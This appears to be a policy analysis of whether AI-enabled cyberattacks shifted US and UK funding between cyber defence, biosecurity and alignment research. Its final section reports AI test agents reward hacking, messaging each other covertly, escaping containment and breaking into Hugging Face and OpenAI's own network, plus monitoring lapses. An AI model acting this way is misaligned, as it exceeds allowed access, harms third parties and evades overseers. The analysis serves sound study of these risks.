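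In June, House Republicans proposed $2.4 billion for CISA. Their bill included $31 million to hire people to counter foreign adversaries such as China, the item that best fits the espionage campaign. But the stated reason was foreign threats in general, and the sum is about 1% of CISA's budget. They also planned to move $100 million from past appropriations to CISA's core work, which is not new money.

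There is little sign that the disclosure prevented a larger cut to CISA's budget. In June 2025 the House subcommittee accepted about 27% of the cut the administration wanted. A year later, after the campaign had become public, it accepted a cut of about $250 million, which was either 35% or 69% of what the president proposed, depending on the budget document used. The baselines differ, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that the subcommittee was no more protective of CISA after the disclosure than before.

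CISA's funding also depends on a dispute about immigration. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* lists $64.4 billion for the Department of Homeland Security in 2026, about 4% of it for CISA. The same bill funds border control and immigration enforcement, and some Democrats wanted tighter limits on that enforcement before they would support the bill. When the White House prepared its 2027 proposal, Congress had still not enacted the 2026 bill and the department's temporary funding had lapsed. In Kingdon's terms, CISA had a recognised problem and plenty of ways to spend money on it, but unlike NIAID in 2001, it faced unfavourable politics.

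### Project Glasswing's credits and cash

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, in April 2026. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a company blog post, accidentally leaked before the announcement, which warned that models would soon exploit vulnerabilities in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Alongside the model, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to find and repair flaws in their software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

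Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Cash accounts for less than 4% of the combined $104 million. The credits, which let organisations run Mythos Preview without paying, should be counted separately because they probably cost Anthropic less than their stated value and recipients cannot use them to pay staff. Some of the recipients are also among the richest companies in the world and could have paid for the model themselves.

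Donations can pay people to repair software, which matters most for open-source projects that depend on a few maintainers. The website mythos.one lists $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two security projects supported through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation.

The credits may nevertheless have done more for security than the cash. According to mythos.one, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, which automated tools had missed despite running five million times. Security contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed with its severity ratings in 89% of cases. Few organisations could have bought such results for $4 million by other means. But the credits cover only finding the flaws, and repairing them requires separate funding.

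Anthropic justified Glasswing by citing the harm that models with these abilities could do to economies, public safety and national security. The trigger was therefore Anthropic's own capability demonstration. The attacks of 2025 may have made the danger easier to believe, but the company made these commitments when it launched a model, five months after it disclosed the espionage campaign.

Anthropic's improvements to its own safeguards were a clear response to the attacks, but it did not publish their cost. The sums for Glasswing are public, but they mainly pay for general cyber defence, and the project's connection to the attacks is weak.

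### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

| Due | Lead | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | CISA | Issue binding instructions on defending civilian federal systems, expand AI-based defences, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools |
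| 2 July | Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches |
| 2 July | White House budget office | Find out whether existing grant programmes have money for AI that detects vulnerabilities |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management | Widen the routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists |
| 1 August | Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency | Create classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and design a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models |
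| No date | Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer would give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section of the order covering the scheme cannot be used to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could have gaps if important developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

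The evidence that Mythos prompted the order is circumstantial but fairly good. Trump signed the order about eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an almost identical draft that the White House was ready to sign in late May, so officials must have written most of it within a few weeks of the announcement. The order doesn't mention Mythos or any attack, but it singles out models by their "advanced cyber capabilities", whether or not anyone has misused them. A briefing from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) gives a similar reason, that models can find unknown flaws, write working attack code and carry out complex operations with little human help.

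The last of those abilities also describes the espionage campaign, so the attacks may have had some influence. The instruction to prosecutors comes closest to describing an AI-orchestrated attack, since it covers "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". But prosecuting attackers under existing laws requires no new research and perhaps little extra money.

The order came with no new money. A president cannot appropriate funds, and this order, as is usual, takes effect only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The budget office was to look for money in existing grant programmes. The Congressional Research Service thought it unclear how the government would pay for the clearinghouse or for expanded services to states and local authorities, and noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. That omission proves little, because the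 administration published its 2027 budget two months before the order, but the work still needed funding.

Congress had an early chance to provide new money. On 5 June, three days after Trump signed the order, a House subcommittee met to consider the 2027 homeland security funding bill. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026), the bill cut CISA's funding by more than $250 million. The full committee sent it to the House a week later as the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 9310* (2026). CISA therefore had more duties and the prospect of less money to carry them out. If Mythos was the trigger, the order followed it quickly but provided no new money.

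### From AI safety to AI security

The Congressional Research Service also describes the order as part of "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. It gives aligning systems with human values as an example of AI safety, a concern it associates with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, and protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks as an example of AI security. This distinction is close to the one between alignment research and misuse defences, although a safety programme can also cover misuse.

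The disclosed attacks cannot have started this shift. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, almost ten months before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign and well before the company noticed it. The attacks and Mythos gave an administration that already preferred security to safety more reason to act on that preference. Another administration might have responded to the same events with a broader programme.

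Some policy still addressed alignment. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security, which the Congressional Research Service also describes. It requires the AI systems that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A model that ignores its operators would fail that requirement even if no hacker were involved. But the requirement is a condition for buying AI systems and doesn't fund research, so an agency could meet it by rejecting unreliable products, without paying anyone to learn how to make better ones.

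The classified tests could indirectly help alignment researchers, because the order allows officials to share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But secrecy will probably keep most academic researchers from seeing them. The tests measure only hacking ability, so any money spent on them counts as spending on misuse defence.

### A stopgap and an election

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by autumn 2026. In September it passed a stopgap that funded the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA, until 11 December. The stopgap also extended a 2015 law that helps companies and the government share information about cyber threats, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Renewing that law is one of the cheapest ways Congress could respond to AI-orchestrated attacks, but lawmakers extended it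 for only a few months. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, identifies Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a long renewal, although both parties and industry supported one.

The annual defence bill was also still pending in early November. Starks quotes Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, on two notable cyber provisions in the Senate's version. One would broadly permit contractors to run offensive cyber operations. The other would require every AI product sold to the Defense Department to come with an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of what went into it. Neither would fund defence against AI agents. A defence authorisation bill mostly sets rules and permits programmes, so even a provision written in response to an AI attack would usually need a separate appropriation.

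Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the election on 3 November, which may change the politics of this funding. Senator Hassan, who had written to the national cyber director about the espionage campaign, is in line to chair the Senate's homeland security committee. She told Starks that Congress needed to reverse the cuts to CISA. Representative Bennie Thompson, who is likely to chair the corresponding House committee, wants to speed up hiring so that CISA can help organisations defend against "AI-enabled cyber-attacks". He also wants to extend a grant programme for states and local governments and give more support to water companies.

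Thompson's statement is the clearest link between AI attacks and a proposed increase in American cyber spending. But he had already opposed the proposed cut in April, citing worries about Iran and China, so AI attacks gave him a new reason to support spending he already wanted. That reason could still matter if it persuades colleagues who did not want to spend the money.

CISA has begun to rebuild after losing nearly a third of its staff. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a strategy that gives the agency a year to review its services and report on progress. If Congress increases CISA's budget in 2027, some of the increase will only restore what the agency had before the espionage campaign. A fair comparison would start from the $2.8 billion it received for 2025, because starting from a reduced budget would count the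 reversal of a cut as a response to AI.

### The British package

The best evidence of new public money comes from Britain, where the government announced a further £90 million over three years for cyber resilience in April 2026, including help for small and medium-sized businesses. It said that hostile states and criminals were increasingly using automated AI systems to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and cited recent advances in frontier AI and a doubling of nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025. The announcement links spending to AI-enabled attacks more directly than any of the American budget documents. However, the money would go through existing schemes, and the word "further" does not establish whether the departments had received an increase or chosen to spend existing funds this way.

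The larger commitment came in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out four security items on 24 October, before the Budget. On 28 October the Chancellor, John Healey, added two more, which Koopman (2026) describes in *Budget 2026*.

| Item | Amount | What it is for | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A £100m laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures | Outside the four bins |
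| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards | Shared work |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | General cyber defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m fund for British firms | General cyber defence |
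| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls | Shared work |
| Cybersecurity for public services | £24m | Hospitals, schools and local authorities | General cyber defence |

The package totals £479 million, of which £154 million, or about a third, goes to general cyber defence. That is a substantial package by British standards, but at any recent exchange rate its general cyber defence money is less than the $250 million that House Republicans proposed to take from CISA for a single year.

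The largest item is for biosecurity, although the espionage campaign and later attacks all targeted computers. American funding after the 2001 anthrax attacks also went well beyond anthrax, but it stayed within biology. A general fear of what AI can do explains the biosecurity money better than a fear of hackers does.

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, twice the public money for the laboratory. Like the Glasswing credits, these cannot pay for a building or a scientist's salary, and the stated amount is a maximum. The Treasury lists them separately from the £165 million.

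### How much could go to alignment?

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests advanced models. HM Treasury says the institute's additional £120 million is meant to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks, by testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The announcement does not divide the money between misuse work and alignment research, or reserve any of it for the grants through which the institute funds alignment research.

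Alignment's share of the package can still be bounded. If a fraction *f* of the institute's £120 million goes to alignment research, and none of the money for the other items does, that share is *f* × £120 million divided by the total. The result depends on which items the total includes and on *f*, which nobody has published.

| Items included | Total | Alignment share if *f* = 1 | Alignment share if *f* = ¼ |
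|---|---|---|---|
| The four items announced on 24 October | £415m | 29% | 7% |
| All six items | £479m | 25% | 6% |
| All six except biosecurity | £314m | 38% | 10% |

The first row uses the same total as EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Its 29% is the maximum share for alignment research, so at least 71% of the money for those four items went to something else. The actual alignment share is almost certainly lower than 29%, because the institute's work includes tests for misuse. The figure of a quarter is only an illustration.

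The National Agentic Security Unit is harder to classify. It is meant to deal with AI systems that escape their controls, which is a misalignment problem if the system was acting on its own. Counting all of its £40 million and all of the institute's money as alignment research would raise alignment's share of the six items to 33%. That would be too generous, because most of the unit's described work is monitoring systems and responding to incidents, rather than researching how to design safer systems. Still, the government would have had little reason to create the unit if it worried only about hackers.

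Pinsent Masons lists £240 million for the institute in the government's spending review of June 2025, five months before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. The new £120 million is half that amount. A spending review normally settles budgets for several years, so an addition this large, 16 months later, suggests that ministers' priorities had changed. But most of the money Britain has committed to the institute since mid-2025 came before the attack and cannot be a response to it.

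The Treasury's entry for the institute also does not specify how many years the £120 million covers. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, while the same sum in one year would be a much larger but less secure increase. It is therefore too early to test, even roughly, whether the increase will persist.

### Attacks, flaws and warnings

The timing of the October package fits several other events better than it fits the espionage campaign, which Anthropic had disclosed 11 months earlier. In the week before the announcement, software flaws known as PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, called that week "a stark reminder" of the weaknesses that AI exposes (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). Ministers could hardly have designed six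 programmes within a few days, so the flaws are more likely to have affected how the government presented the money than how much it provided.

The government had outlined much of its thinking on 12 October, 16 days before the £40 million unit. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that two pilots had used frontier models to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The pilots gave officials a working proposal to expand, much as NIAID's grant system gave the White House somewhere to send biodefence money. In the same announcement, the government covered the danger of AI systems that evade human oversight and promised to work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

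On the same day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different kind of reason. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) referred to "extraordinary predictions" that AI companies and their employees had made in recent weeks, and said the government should take such warnings extremely seriously. As triggers, these predictions count as expert statements. Incidents in which an AI agent acted without an attacker, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, may also have influenced the parts of the package that concern control.

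Misuse was also one of the reasons for the October investment, which the security minister, Dan Jarvis, described as a way to stay ahead of people who "seek to use AI to do us harm". But that phrase covers possible biological attacks as well as actual cyberattacks, and it does not refer specifically to the 2025 campaign. The April announcement is better evidence that AI-enabled attacks influenced British spending, although it involved less money.

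Britain would probably still have announced something like the October package if Anthropic had never disclosed the espionage campaign. Mythos had shown what models could do to software, the pilots had shown that defenders could use similar models, and the companies' warnings had become harder to ignore. Without a record of real attacks, the cyber items might have been somewhat smaller or later. There is a much weaker case that the disclosure affected the biosecurity money or the unit for AI systems outside their controls.

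## Where did money for alignment research come from in the same period?

Most of the publicly disclosed money for alignment research in 2025 and 2026 came from one American philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Governments, AI developers and other donors added smaller or less clearly defined amounts. None of the funders cited an attack in their published explanations for these commitments. The table lists the main commitments alongside the incidents, which are in italics.

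| Date | Funder and recipient | Amount | Reason given by the funder or recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | British-led coalition, for the Alignment Project | Over £15m | Today's methods of control may not work on more capable systems |
| August 2025 | *Anthropic discloses the extortion case* | – | – |
| 13 November 2025 | *Anthropic discloses the espionage campaign* | – | – |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and other new partners, for the Alignment Project | £12m more | Independent researchers can test ideas that developers neglect |
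| April 2026 | *Anthropic announces Mythos Preview* | – | – |
| 1 June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, for AI resilience | Over $130m across four areas | Society must prepare for AI's risks as fast as AI improves |
| By June 2026 | US agencies, for AI Forge | Not published | Companies neglect some problems that matter to national security |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, for Resolution | Up to $160m | Superintelligence may come soon, and models can now help with alignment theory |
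| July 2026 | *OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face* | – | – |
| 15 October 2026 | NVIDIA, for British researchers | Computing worth $250m over five years | None reported |

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a useful test because it began before Anthropic disclosed either of its 2025 cases and grew afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs it with partners that include its Canadian counterpart, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants of up to £1 million each, and up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. Ministers argued that current methods for controlling AI would probably not be enough for later systems. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our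 time".

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners raised the total funding to £27 million. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The three projects it chose as examples have little to do with hacking. The non-profit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Stanford researchers are trying to make the outcome of a model's training more predictable, and economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

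OpenAI provided £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money. Business Today (2026) reported the grant on 20 February, 14 weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* doesn't mention the campaign. It argues that independent researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit a developer's plans, and that this would matter most if today's dominant methods stopped working. OpenAI also said the money would let AISI fund more of the projects it had already vetted. The grant's timing therefore probably owes more to the programme's schedule than to the campaign.

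In February AISI said that applications for another round of the programme would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. AISI may have decided to spend the money on alignment in some other way, but a year of AI-run attacks was evidently not enough to secure a second round.

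### Coefficient Giving

Irving now leads Resolution, a non-profit that began in June 2026 and within weeks received more money than the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, which Pirate Wires (2026) says was announced in the week of 10 July. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, the base alone is about three times the £27 million that AISI and its partners divided among 60 projects.

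Resolution plans to use AI to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment. Its founders think models have only recently become good enough at theory for this to be worthwhile, and that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. They also want to narrow the gap in resources between non-profits and the companies building the models. These reasons don't depend on hackers having used AI agents.

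The grant was part of a much larger increase. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives annual totals for the organization's work on AI, which covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field).

| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $30m |
| 2025 | $351m | $65m |
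| 2026 | Over $1bn expected for the full year | Over $150m for part of the year |

AI and biosecurity funding both roughly doubled in 2025, and biosecurity funding had more than doubled again with months left in 2026. If AI-orchestrated attacks were driving the growth in AI funding, it should have grown clearly faster than biosecurity funding after 2025. It may still grow somewhat faster over the full year, but Coefficient Giving also increased its spending on global health and farm animal welfare, which suggests that much of the growth had a common cause.

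The foundation gives two main reasons for moving faster on AI. Its leaders now think transformative AI may arrive sooner, because of rapid progress in models' abilities, the spread of coding agents, and the growth of AI companies' revenue. They also expect many new donors and want research groups to be large enough to use the money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports an estimate by the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That increase depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and only some of it would go to AI safety. Future alignment funding may therefore depend more on AI companies' share prices than on the number of cyberattacks their models help carry out.

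Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the foundation's funding for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger attributes the increase to a call for proposals. His staff issued it after deciding in early 2025, months before the espionage campaign, that better models had made safety experiments more practical.

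Berger wrote the letter in March 2026, four months after the campaign became public, and warned that the foundation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. He was willing to accept slower growth if staff needed the time to help start new organisations. So the disclosure had not led him to plan for the huge increase that followed. Either something changed after March, or the foundation found good projects faster than he had expected.

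### What has the OpenAI Foundation funded?

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could eventually give far more than Coefficient Giving. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes a tax filing that values the foundation's stake in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and reports only $41 million in giving that year. The foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing.

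Alignment belongs to its AI resilience programme. On 1 June 2026 the programme's head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, set out four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: biology, cyber defence, model safety and young people. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment. He still considers it critical, but now "only one part of the puzzle". His model safety area is broader than alignment research, since it includes independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely.

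Zaremba said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but did not say how much each of the four areas would receive. Since then, the clearest example of a grant to one area is $17.2 million to SecureBio, a non-profit, for a monitoring system that looks for new pathogens before they spread widely. If that grant is part of the $130 million, biology has at least 13% of the total. The foundation has not said how the remaining $113 million or so is divided. An equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, but there is no reason to expect one. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project came from the company, so it does not show how much of the foundation's money goes to model safety.

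The foundation has disclosed more about its medical funding. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described some of the recipients. Similar detail about the resilience grants would show whether a funder that can choose among misuse, misalignment and other harms gives alignment a large share.

The list of areas offers one clue about what influences the foundation. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, named only young people, biosecurity and model safety as the first priorities for resilience in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. By June the foundation had added cyber defence. The espionage campaign had already been public for four months in March, so it had not been enough to put cyber defence on the list. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the two lists, which fits the change better, though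 Zaremba refers only to AI's general progress in finding flaws and writing code. Model safety was on both lists, so whatever prompted the foundation to add cyber defence does not explain its interest in alignment.

One recipient, SecureBio, did cite cyber incidents in explaining its grant. It pointed to models that had compromised other companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and argued that abilities in hacking and biology grow together, so similar surprises might follow in biology. These incidents involved no outside attacker, and the grant was for detecting disease, not for alignment research. Cyber incidents can evidently help to justify spending in a quite different field.

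### AI Forge and NVIDIA

The clearest example of an American government programme for alignment research is AI Forge, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It brings together universities, AI companies and security agencies to work on 15 research problems in three areas. Interpretability means making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. Control means producing verifiable evidence that a model stays within set limits, and keeping meaningful human control over more capable models. Adversarial robustness means making models work as intended under deliberate attack.

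The first two areas are alignment research. The third is closer to the shared category, because an enemy who tricks a military model is misusing it, but a model that resists such tricks is also more reliable in general. AI Forge describes an attacker who targets an AI system, unlike the spies in 2025, who used one to attack networks.

NSF justifies AI Forge by saying that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial use, even when they matter to national security. It ties the programme to the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, before either of Anthropic's disclosures. Trump's preference for security over safety therefore did not exclude alignment research that could be presented as making AI dependable for soldiers and intelligence officers. NSF gave no budget when it asked universities to describe their expertise by 22 June 2026, so the programme could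 be large or very small.

NVIDIA's pledge has a stated dollar value but is harder to classify. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that British researchers will receive computing worth an average of $50 million a year. Oxford, University College London and Imperial College are taking part. The research covers the safety of AI agents, the security of open models, and defence against real threats, so at least part of the pledge is for misuse defences. Like the Glasswing credits, the pledge is not cash, and NVIDIA had not settled which British cloud companies would supply the computing or on what terms. NVIDIA also plans to invest in five British start-ups, but they work mostly on subjects unrelated to AI safety, such as quantum computing and brain disease.

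Smaller programmes also combine alignment and cyber-defence research. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits per project (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Its suggested topics include how alignment fails, and whether training can make a model better at defending computers without making it much better at attacking them. Researchers could apply to work on either, so the programme's total, if published, would not show how much went to alignment.

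### How much is there in total?

No recent estimate of alignment spending seems to cover both companies and outside funders. Even a single funder's total for one year depends heavily on what one counts.

| Coefficient Giving's spending in 2024 | Amount | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment and oversight | About $12m | Transformer |
| Technical AI safety | $46m | Coefficient Giving |
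| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | Coefficient Giving |

The smallest figure comes from *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a publication that the foundation itself mainly funds. The largest is 14 times as big. Both may be right, because safety research includes work on misuse, and fieldbuilding pays for people who may go on to study alignment or misuse. But comparing the $12 million for 2024 with the $1 billion expected for 2026 would wrongly suggest an eightyfold increase.

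Individual grants give a rough minimum for 2026. Coefficient Giving has committed $108 million to Resolution without conditions, and an initial $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit known for work on controlling models that might be misaligned. Stan reports a figure of $36 million for Redwood, which may be an earlier grant or about one year's share. With the larger Redwood figure, the three grants total almost $190 million. If technical safety received 45% of the wider AI total, as it did in 2025, it would get about $450 million in 2026. Alignment alone would get less, since some technical safety research concerns misuse.

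Spending inside companies is probably larger, but they have published little that would settle it. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety, and Zaremba says AI companies put "substantial resources" into model safety. Resolution wants a more even footing with the leading developers, which also implies that they have far more to spend. Even OpenAI might find it difficult to give an exact figure, as it describes its safety work as tightly integrated with building and deploying models. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is alignment work that also improves a product.

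OpenAI's contributions are easier to compare. It gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports a commitment to cyber defence more than 130 times as large. Much of the larger sum seems to consist of AI tools, training and technical help, so the real difference in cost is probably smaller. But the cyber defence commitment would have to cost OpenAI less than a hundredth of its stated value for the two contributions to be equal.

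### What the dates can show

Anthropic's disclosures came too late to have prompted the launch of the Alignment Project or the decision behind Coefficient Giving's growth in 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face also came too late to have prompted the Resolution grant. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test in July, but Resolution and the foundation must have started talking by the end of May, because six weeks passed between their first conversation and the confirmation of the grant.

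The dates of later funding are less informative because funders move at very different speeds. AISI took almost seven months from launching its programme to announcing the winners. A grant from a programme like that, announced long after an attack, could be unrelated to it or could be a real response that looks too late. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. A funder that fast could have responded to the espionage campaign before Christmas 2025. But Coefficient Giving's staff only streamlined their procedures in spring 2026, so their lack of a response that winter is weaker evidence than it seems.

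The reasons funders give are more useful, though they may be incomplete. Coefficient Giving shortened its timelines because of the "rise of agentic coding," which involves much the same skills that Claude used against GTG-1002's targets. The campaign may have been one more sign of progress for people already watching closely. But they had plenty of other signs, including test results and their own daily use of the models, so they probably learned less from a threat report than a member of Congress did. Private foundations also don't need to wait for a policy window, and Berger could spend more without first persuading a legislature that the danger was real.

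In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face break-in, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The timing suggests a link more strongly than that of any other funding in the foundation's record. However, the foundation mentions the break-in only to say that Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate it, and the faster procedures introduced that spring could account for much of the increase.

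## Does money move differently when a model acts without an attacker?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face without any person directing them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents left the test environment and attacked other companies' systems. In both this case and the 2025 espionage campaign, AI agents did most of the work of a real intrusion, but people chose the targets only in the campaign. If attacks bring money for misuse defences and accidents bring money for alignment research, the responses to the two cases should differ.

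### What happened during the test

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest account. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents responsible for the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to persist and collaborate. The others ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one customers use.

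OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and some got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained login details and some internal data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to the test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

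The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and were more likely to try something forbidden the longer they worked on a task.

### The warning signs

Agents began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, during training, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test and to the agents' improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service.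 They repaired it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. So some people in the company had the relevant information, but it had not reached those who could have acted on it. OpenAI also had software to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work, but was not using it on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

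OpenAI's investigators also found that training may have taught the model to behave this way. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, which makes a model more likely to do something similar again. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which its tools did not allow. It took control of the machine to change the time, and OpenAI's training system rewarded that too. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, such probing became more common, and agents increasingly shared data with each other without permission.

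This is good evidence that training rewarded the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused the break-in. The model presumably also became more capable during training, so it may have become better at finding openings without becoming more willing to use them. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and compare the two, but OpenAI did not report doing this. The explanation may still apply elsewhere, since Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also identified its training environments as a source of similar behaviour in its models.

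### A security failure or an alignment failure?

Experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this reading, OpenAI told a model to hack, removed its safeguards and failed to contain it. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thought the test itself was normal but that OpenAI should have cut it off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard criticised both the containment and the monitoring.

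Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word if it meant that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He considered hacking another company "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task, but did not think the model had developed malicious goals. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and blames it on cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents' readiness to adopt each other's goals.

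The agents' written reasoning favours Hobbhahn's interpretation. One agent noted that its instructions were to attack the test's target, not Hugging Face, paused, and carried on after another agent told it to. A few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. The instructions alone don't easily explain why some agents recognised a limit that others ignored. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also found that agents generally realised the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway.

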